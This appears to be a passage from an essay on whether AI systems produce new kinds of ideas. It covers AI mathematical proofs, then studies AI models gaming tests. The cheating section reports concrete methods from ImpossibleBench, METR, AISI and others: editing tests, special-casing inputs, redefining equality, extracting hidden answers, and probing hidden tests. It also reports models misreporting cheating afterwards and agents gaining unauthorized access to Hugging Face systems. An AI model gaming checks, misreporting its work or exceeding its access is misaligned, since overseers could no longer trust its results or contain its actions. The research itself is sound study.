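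The reply shows that Stenberg's standard would exclude most experts' work, but a few experts do meet it. In 2018, for example, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack unlike anything in the curl scan. It targets processors that guess which instructions will come next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Designers had assumed that the discarded work left no trace an attacker could use, but the researchers showed that it changed which data the processor kept in fast memory, so an attacker could work out secrets by timing how quickly data arrived. Many people then found related attacks.

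### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden's three types of creativity make Stenberg's objection more precise. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within a *conceptual space*, an established way of thinking with its own rules. *Transformational* creativity changes one of those rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before.

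One of Boden's examples of transformation was August Kekulé's account of benzene. Chemists had pictured the carbon atoms in such molecules as open chains. Kekulé proposed that the chain closed into a ring, which gave chemists a new family of structures to explore.

Searching new code for an integer overflow is exploration. Finding the OpenBSD flaw was closer to combination, because Mythos had to connect an overflow with a missing check that was normally harmless. The discovery of Spectre looks like transformation, because it overturned an assumption about what an attacker could observe. In these terms, Stenberg objects that AI tools explore and combine but don't transform.

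However, the type assigned to a discovery depends on how one describes the space, so two people can agree on the facts and still classify it differently. If the space of Go is every legal move, AlphaGo's move 37 was exploration. If it is the set of moves that professionals considered reasonable, the move helped change the space itself. Spectre can also count as a combination, since researchers already knew how to extract secrets by timing a processor's memory.

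Hassabis sets a higher standard when he says that true original invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. That would require a new conceptual space, whereas AlphaGo found a new strategy in an existing one. AlphaGo clearly did not meet this standard, but neither has Lee Sedol, and hardly anyone else has. The standard would also be slow to apply, because people learned how deep Go is by playing it for centuries.

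### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematics offers better evidence than software, because experts have examined several AI proofs in detail and said which ideas they consider new. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946.

In an ordinary square grid, a point away from the edge has four partners at distance 1. Shrinking the grid can give it more, because points several steps apart can then be at distance 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a point has 12 partners. Four are five steps away along an axis, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². If neighbouring points are 1/√1105 apart, a point has 32 partners, because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways.

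Larger grids allow distances at which points have more partners. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, and that the average number of partners would always grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n*<sup>0.001</sup>. The model found arrangements in which this average grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>ε</sup> for a fixed ε greater than zero, which refutes the conjecture however small ε is. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>.

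The key idea is to replace the grid with points from other number systems. A grid point is a number *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i² = −1. Each member of the other systems is still a point in the plane, but describing it takes more whole numbers, for example *a* + *b*√2 + *c*i + *d*i√2. The count of whole numbers is the system's *degree*, so the grid has degree 2 and this example has degree 4.

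The obvious way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one such system and take larger and larger sets of points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks*, explains that this gives Erdős's original result whichever system one chooses. The calculation gives no reason to think that changing the system would help. The model instead fixed the size limit on the points and used an infinite sequence of systems of increasing degree.

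If, for example, each step up in degree multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2, ten steps would give 10<sup>30</sup> points with 1,024 partners each, or roughly (10<sup>30</sup>)<sup>0.1</sup>. The exponent would be the same after a hundred steps, so ε would be about 0.1. The real numbers are far less favourable, and the argument works only if the systems don't become too unwieldy as their degree rises. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build suitable sequences of systems.

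### Was the construction new?

Most of the tools already existed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's own. He thinks some specialists may be a little disappointed that it adds no powerful new geometric tools, though it shows that number theory can contribute more to such problems than people had suspected.

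Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. He describes the proof as very human but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them out. He points out that Erdős fixed the number system and varied the primes, whereas the model fixed the primes and varied the number system. Number theorists know this reversal well, but they much less often let the degree of the number system rise too.

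Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture with a changing family of number systems, but he limited their degree. He had considered letting the degree grow and found that "very scary", because such calculations are hard to follow and often fail. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine who wrote *Remarks* would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent a similar amount of time on it. But nobody had a particular reason to ask, because most people believed Erdős and few specialists in this kind of geometry also knew the necessary number theory. On her account, the model's achievement was largely to bring together a problem and tools that people had kept apart, which is what Boden meant by combination.

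Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how surprising a proof is by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*,

for whichever set of hints makes the total smallest. The first term is 2<sup>*k*</sup> because an expert without the hints could try every possible string of *k* bits. If *t* is 20, a proof that needs 3 bits of hints has a difficulty of 28, while one that needs 10 bits has a difficulty of 1,044. Standard advice gets a short code, as in a book of common hints, so only unusual ideas make a proof much more difficult.

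For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests two hints, "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction". Sawin adds a more specific one, which is to try number systems of increasing degree while limiting the size of the primes. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints needed is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed many more. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

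Gowers's measure has an advantage over Boden's types because it allows for degrees of novelty. But it still depends on which experts one has in mind, and so far it rests on untested guesses about hints.

### Covering a network twice

The *cycle double cover conjecture* concerns networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that in any network without a *bridge* (a line whose removal would cut one part off from another), one can choose cycles, or closed routes, that together use every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, since every edge borders two faces.

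OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture in just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel, according to The Decoder. The proof begins with known results that reduce the problem to networks in which three lines meet at every point, and that allow each line to be given one of seven labels so that the three labels at each point cancel out.

The key step turns each label into a pair of symbols from a set of eight. If every symbol occurs twice or not at all at each point, the lines carrying a given symbol form cycles. Each line carries two symbols, so the cycles cover it exactly twice.

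Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations, and Wood made a similar complaint about the unit distance paper. Missing citations make novelty harder to judge, because a reader who doesn't know the literature may credit the model with ideas that other people published.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The proof of the *Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture* is a stronger candidate for a new idea. The conjecture implies that if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, an ordinary computer can answer it for most strings without needing exponentially more readings of the string. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof in November 2026. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run.

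The conjecture in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) can be pictured as a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds its own positive or negative amount to the reading when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a switch is the squared change in the reading when the switch is flipped, averaged over all settings. According to the conjecture, if the reading varies appreciably and *d* is small, at least one switch has considerable influence, however many switches there are.

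PSI gives the example 0.1 + 0.5*x*<sub>4</sub> + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>3</sub>, where each *x* is 0 or 1. Flipping *x*<sub>4</sub> always changes the total by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*<sub>1</sub> changes the total by 0.2, and only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The quantum computer's chance of answering yes behaves like such a formula. An ordinary computer can estimate that chance by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the unread bits hardly matter.

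The proof relies on *certificates*, sets of bits that settle the answer. If three people decide by majority vote, two yes votes are a certificate. A *fractional certificate* instead gives each bit a weight, so that changing the answer requires flipping bits with a total weight of at least 1. When all three people vote yes, a weight of 1/2 each is enough, because two of them would have to switch. The weights add up to 1.5, compared with 2 bits for the ordinary certificate.

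Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain which parts were already known. Other researchers had shown that a dial with a small *d* has cheap fractional certificates. The central new step is an inequality showing that cheap certificates force some bit to be influential. In a simplified form, the largest influence is at least

μ(1 − μ) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> · *m*<sub>1</sub>),

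where μ is the share of inputs with the answer yes, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the median costs of certificates for no and yes. In the majority vote, μ is 1/2 and both medians are 2, so the formula guarantees an influence of at least 1/16. The true figure is 1/2, because one person's vote matters whenever the other two disagree.

As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved such an inequality even for ordinary certificates. In 2023 Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed using a related statement to help prove the conjecture, but Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample to that statement. The research system therefore needed a different central statement and a way to prove it.

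The proof also borrows heavily from earlier work. Blanc and colleagues connect each of its main steps to it, and told PSI that everything comes together "in a rather magical way". In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) discloses that copies of the model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that people would very likely have proved it with some more years of work, though he had not yet understood the proof at the time.

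Some evidence already suggests that the inequality is useful apart from the rest of the argument. Days after PSI's announcement, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, combined a special case of it with their own method and needed nothing else from the AI's proof. An idea that others can reuse elsewhere is more than a rearrangement of known results, but one new inequality in an established field is a much smaller change than one like Kekulé's.

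### From the quasi-Riemann to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from a set that mathematicians understand well, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its centre line. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is only that they stay a fixed distance from the strip's edges.

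In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but this one connected old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The result shows that whether a proof introduces new concepts or combines known ones is a poor guide to its importance. Maksym Radziwiłł said most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one, so this combination of known ideas achieved more than many new concepts do.

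On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the result the next day. But Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge did not release an explanation in ordinary mathematical language.

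Without such an explanation, it is hard to judge whether the main idea is new. The proof could consist of known techniques used on an enormous scale or contain a concept that nobody has described, and neither its verification in Lean nor its length shows which. Alpöge admitted that he had made the proof long as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

### A "completely new bizarre code"

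The best candidate for a new kind of mathematical idea comes from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on the same day as the quasi-Riemann proof. The conjecture implies that it is extremely hard to find even a solution close to the best one for many problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

Proofs in this area often use a *code*, a way of spreading information over many bits so that a few random checks can reveal a false answer. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, wrote to her husband, Aaronson, that the AI "invents a completely new bizarre code". She would have expected one of two other codes, and this one's repeated, nested construction struck her as alien. Aaronson published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

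An expert who knows the usual codes can readily notice an unusual one, so this is stronger evidence than the general astonishment at the results. But Moshkovitz was writing on the first night, when hardly anyone understood the proof, and she complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help. She also thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist. Readers may later recognize the strange construction as a variant of something familiar, or find that it works for other problems too.

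Early impressions of another result suggest a known kind of strategy instead. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, which means roughly that some formulas are easy to write down but need enormous numbers of additions and multiplications to compute. Aaronson's first reading, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), was that both proofs use a very difficult form of compression and then finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place, and mathematicians have used it since the 19th century. The compression step may still be new.

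### Weaknesses in cryptography

The flaws in curl and OpenBSD were mistakes in programs. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are more fundamental than programming mistakes because they have always existed in the affected methods, and even a perfect program that used those methods would have them.

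According to the companies, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Those methods rely on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and didn't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

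Outsiders therefore can't yet judge what kind of discovery this was. From the companies' description, the models could have improved a known attack until it became dangerous, combined attacks from different fields, or found an approach that cryptographers had never considered. The companies also didn't explain how much the human researchers contributed, or whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

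The secrecy is reasonable because publishing a method would help attackers before people could replace the affected systems. But the companies could let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings privately and publish only an assessment of how much the methods differ from known attacks.

### How to judge a new kind

Experts could make more progress on the dispute if they first agreed on what counts as a new kind. A software flaw might qualify if it fits no type in the public catalogues of weaknesses and then leads people to similar flaws in other programs. For mathematics, they might use the length of Gowers's hints or count the other problems people solve with the same idea.

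Judges should then apply these criteria without knowing whether a person or an AI produced the work. Someone who expects a model to recombine its training data may look harder for precedents in its proof than in a colleague's, while someone impressed by a famous result may not look hard enough. The judges should also assess some human discoveries that specialists already regard as new kinds, because their verdicts on the AI's work would mean little if they failed to recognize those.

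Judges might recognize an AI paper by its strange prose or missing citations, so to hide the source, an editor would have to rewrite every entry in the same style and add the citations. Famous results would be useless for the test because judges would already know who proved them.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Judges could list the approaches they would have tried before they read a proof, so that they couldn't later call an idea obvious if nobody had listed it. Researchers could also test Wood's belief directly on a different problem. An AI company that had solved an open problem but not announced the result could ask a team of experts to work on it, telling them only whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. If the experts found the same idea within a few weeks, it was probably within reach of existing methods. If they failed, the company could give them one hint at a time and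 record how many they needed.

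## Whether gaming a test shows problem-solving ability

When an AI system games a test, it finds something nobody asked for, unlike the proofs AI systems found, which mathematicians wanted. People disagree about whether gaming a test shows any ability to solve problems.

Gaming a test raised a different question once language-model agents began doing it. The evolutionary search that produced falling towers could not recognize that a tower defeated the purpose of the task. A language model receives its task in words and has learned what tests are for from a great deal of text. It can work out what the user wants, sometimes even write that a shortcut violates that intent, and still take the shortcut.

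### What models report about their shortcuts

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied this behaviour by examining the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out as they work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew they were going against users' intentions when they cheated. OpenAI's o3 gamed 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, as Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*.

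Later that year, METR (2025) described a collection of 10,919 records of agents at work, including 103 in which a model gamed a task without being prompted to. In one, the agent had to speed up a program that trained a model further. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. The 103 cases make up about 1% of the records, but METR warns against treating this as a typical rate because it found them by searching for odd scores and suspicious keywords.

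In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. They had two models, one of which was also among those tested, read the reasoning behind 467 cheating runs. In their reasoning, the tested models recognized the conflict in 97% of these runs, called their own approach a hack or cheating in 34%, and considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice in 35%.

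Models give less clear answers when asked about their behaviour afterwards. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Many had not mentioned cheating in their reasoning, although some had considered whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead.

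Finding a shortcut and recognizing that it defeats a task's purpose are different abilities, and a contradiction between a test and its instructions can be very easy to spot.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR couldn't say how capable a leading model was because the model had gamed its tests. METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself works.

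Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

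METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

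The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. The lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

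METR considers none of the three measurements robust. All of them depend on how well METR detected cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure may also understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly too. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

The highest figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure, since the longest take a person about a day. With *b* equal to 1, a model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 hours. If counting cheats as successes raises that share to 90%, the horizon rises to 72 hours, although nobody has given the model a task that long.

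The 270-hour figure is unjustified even if finding a loophole counts as real problem solving, because METR timed how long people took to solve the tasks honestly. A person might need only ten minutes to exploit a loophole in an eight-hour task, so counting the exploit as an eight-hour success credits the model with work it didn't do.

METR instead based its overall judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

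### Tests that no honest program can pass

Deciding whether an odd solution to one of METR's tasks counts as cheating can be difficult. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) reports that all eight models it covers showed one suspicious pattern, inspecting the build system's settings, when asked to repair the build. It concludes that this was ordinary engineering.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem by making honest success impossible. It takes two established sets of programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. A correct function fails this test, so any program that passes must violate the instructions, and the pass rate measures how often the system cheats.

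Each task had two versions. The *one-off* version changed a single expected answer. The *conflicting* version kept the original test and added another that contradicted it. Models could see the tests and try again after a failure. The instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to large programs. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

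- Some models edited the tests.
- Some wrote a special case for the exact input in the test.
- Some made a program count how often a test had called it, so that it could give different answers to the same question.
- Some changed what "equal" meant. When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving it a way to flag the problem and stop reduced its rate from 54% to 9%.

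Ozer and Nti applied the same idea to newer models, using 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions. They ran each model 120 times.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
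| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

Ozer and Nti had told the models to follow the specification, but had also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They later added that the specification took priority and that the models should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs with this guidance. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from how the models resolved two conflicting instructions.

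Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a change in instructions can also increase cheating. Of 68 agents using GPT-5.6 Luna that were given an empty record of earlier work, 4 cheated on an impossible task. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

These experiments are good at measuring whether a model will cheat, but much less informative about its ingenuity. A special case for the number 7 takes one line of code, and Claude Opus 5.5 could certainly write it, so its score of zero reflects what it was willing to do in that setting. GPT-5 did something cleverer by creating a value that equals everything, but this uses a standard feature of the programming language.

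### Adaptation to an unfamiliar environment

On one reading, a model that finds a loophole in an environment it has never encountered has adapted to that environment. It has to learn how the score works, notice that some action raises the score without doing the task, and take that action. People would credit an engineer who found an unknown flaw in the same way, whatever they thought of the engineer's honesty.

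The best evidence for this reading comes from loopholes that researchers planted. Roth and colleagues added new bugs to five text-based puzzles and let models browse files that included the faulty source code. In their version of Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the program accepted shorter guesses and filled in the missing letters correctly. In Minesweeper, choosing a square that was already open revealed where the mines were.

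Twelve models exploited these bugs in an average of about 35% of trials, each a series of three games. The models could not have read about the bugs, because the researchers had just invented them. In a separate Wordle experiment, models that cheated by opening a hidden answer file often did so only after several games, and then almost always did it again. By contrast, the network that found the million-point bug in Q\*bert could not reliably repeat its success.

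But some of the bugs were easy to trigger by accident. One version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle let the player place a large disk on a smaller one, which a model might do because it had lost track of the rules. Roth and colleagues accept that weaker models may have done this. Qwen3.6-plus exploited the planted bugs most, in 50% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro least, in 8%. But in the games where they didn't cheat, Gemini won 62% and Qwen 44%. If exploiting the bugs mainly took skill, the stronger player would probably have done it more.

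ImpossibleBench also provides evidence for adaptation. Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model needs time to understand the code in a large program even to find a shortcut. Some gaming therefore seems to require real work on an unfamiliar problem.

Gaming a test can also involve systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents seeking better scores in a cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

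### Habits learned in training

The other reading is that a model that exploits a loophole in a new environment is reusing a shortcut it learned in training, because test environments resemble each other and have the same weaknesses. Many environments contain tests that the model can edit, or a stored answer or scoring code that it can read. Developers train models by reinforcement learning in many such environments. If a shortcut earned a reward there, training would have made the model more likely to try it elsewhere.

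Similar tricks recur across evaluations. The US standards agency NIST quotes METR's observation from January 2025 that models modified tests or scoring code and obtained existing answers. It adds that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark questions online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%. A model can look up answers in many environments with little insight into any of them.

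Training experiments show that a tendency to game one kind of task can carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat in a simple testbed also cheated on harder programming problems of a different kind, though less often. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming on programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

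The result of the second experiment is hard to explain as the repetition of one trick, because learning to flatter a user doesn't teach a model how to defeat a software test. The training more likely increased the model's willingness to use tricks it had already learned elsewhere.

Differences between models also suggest that training matters more than general ability. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more often. It concludes that the details of training have a large influence. Its finding conflicts with ImpossibleBench, where stronger models generally cheated more, and with Krakovna and colleagues' expectation that gaming would increase with ability.

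A good record in one setting may not hold in another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven models on machine-learning tasks that they could solve honestly or through a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 took the shortcut most often, in 76.1% of cases, although its successor Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced the average rate by only about six percentage points.

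Models can also pick up a habit of cheating within a single conversation. Vaid showed agents a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. On a new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. A model that exploits a loophole repeatedly, as in the Wordle games, may therefore be continuing a pattern in its recent text as well as applying its understanding of the loophole.

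The evidence suggests that models try to cheat mainly out of habit and succeed partly by adapting. The planted bugs were new, but most consisted of a missing check of a familiar type, so exploiting them is like finding a new instance of a known kind of software flaw.

### Loopholes of a new type

A better test would include loopholes of a type that was absent from the model's training. Researchers could invent an environment with its own rules and scoring, then plant some loopholes of familiar types and others that depend on rules found nowhere else. Both sets should require about the same number of steps. If models found the familiar loopholes far more often, that would support the view that they reuse strategies learned in training. Similar success on both sets would support the view that they adapt to new rules.

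The researchers would need to search the training data for descriptions of the new type. Outsiders can do this only for models whose data is public, such as Olmo 3. The researchers should also measure how often random play triggers each loophole, as ARC-AGI-3's designers measured how often it wins a level.

Researchers could separate a model's ability to find exploits from its willingness to use them by running the test twice, once with exploits forbidden and once with an explicit request to find them. A model that used no exploits in the first run but found many in the second would be able to find loopholes and willing to leave them alone when told to.

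Researchers could also change the loophole halfway through the test. A model repeating a habit would probably keep trying the old action, while one that understood the scoring should look for what had changed. Before each exploit, the researchers could ask the model to predict how the action would affect the score. A correct prediction about an unfamiliar rule would be much stronger evidence of problem solving than a high score.

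## What selected anecdotes can and cannot show

People usually hear about an unexpected AI solution because somebody found it striking enough to report. Few people describe the runs where a system did nothing interesting. This *selection effect* can make a system look capable when it was only lucky.

### One success in how many runs?

Suppose a capable system has a 1% chance of finding a clever solution on each run, and a weak system has a 0.01% chance. A researcher runs one of them once, without knowing which, and it finds the solution. This result is 100 times as likely from the capable system as from the weak one, so if the researcher thought the two equally likely beforehand, they should now be about 99% sure that this is the capable one.

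Suppose the researcher reports only that the system succeeded at least once in *n* runs. The chance of such a report is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the system's chance of success on each run, either 1% or 0.01%.

| Runs | Chance of at least one success, capable system | Chance of at least one success, weak system | Odds in favour of the capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 to 1 |
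| 100 | 63% | 1% | 64 to 1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 9.5% | 10.5 to 1 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.00005 to 1 |

After 100,000 runs, either system would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so a report of one success barely helps tell them apart. The total number of successes would distinguish them, because the capable system should have about 1,000 and the weak one about 10.

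The same problem can arise when the runs are spread across many laboratories. If a thousand teams make 100 runs each and only the teams with a success publish, readers don't see the other teams' failures, even though every team has been honest.

But selection can only explain results that luck could plausibly produce. If the weak system succeeded once in a trillion runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100,000 runs would be one in 10 million, and a single report would again be strong evidence. Generating random text 100,000 times, for example, would not produce a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. To judge an anecdote, we have to estimate how likely at least one such result would be under the less interesting explanation, counting all the attempts, including unreported ones.

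### Anecdotes about clever animals

Psychologists met this problem in the 19th century. George Romanes filled his 1882 book *Animal Intelligence* with stories of clever animals, many of them sent in by correspondents. Thorndike, in an 1898 study also titled *Animal Intelligence*, complained that such books were eulogies of animals and not psychology. He pointed out that nobody writes to a professor about the thousands of cats that yowl helplessly behind closed doors, but if one cat claws at the doorknob, all the books treat it as representative of the feline mind.

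In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule now called *Morgan's canon*: don't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain what it did. His fox terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog push its head between the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and it needed weeks of repetition before it went straight to the right spot. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

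Even a full count of failures may not reveal how a system gets its answers. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems, tapping out the answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts appeared to confirm it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to. Hans failed, because he had been reading unintended cues in the questioner's posture, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. A complete record of Hans's earlier performances would have shown a high success rate without revealing the mistake. The same paper describes an image classifier that recognized horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures contained a copyright tag.

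*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s suffered from both selective reporting and cueing. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers had not estimated how often apt combinations would occur by chance, so this apparent invention of a phrase could have been a coincidence. If one random pair of signs in 500 suited the occasion, a chimpanzee that made 2,000 random pairs would have a 98% chance of producing at least one apt phrase.

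The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that apes could learn language, recorded every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his analysis in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

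Scepticism can also go too far. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how fear of treating animals as human led 20th-century researchers to deny them complex thought. Later work found such thought in apes, crows, parrots and octopuses. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, warns of a "mimicry trap", in which people accept that a performance happened but dismiss it as imitation or contamination. He finds this pattern in reactions to the enslaved 18th-century poet Phillis Wheatley, to animals and to language models.

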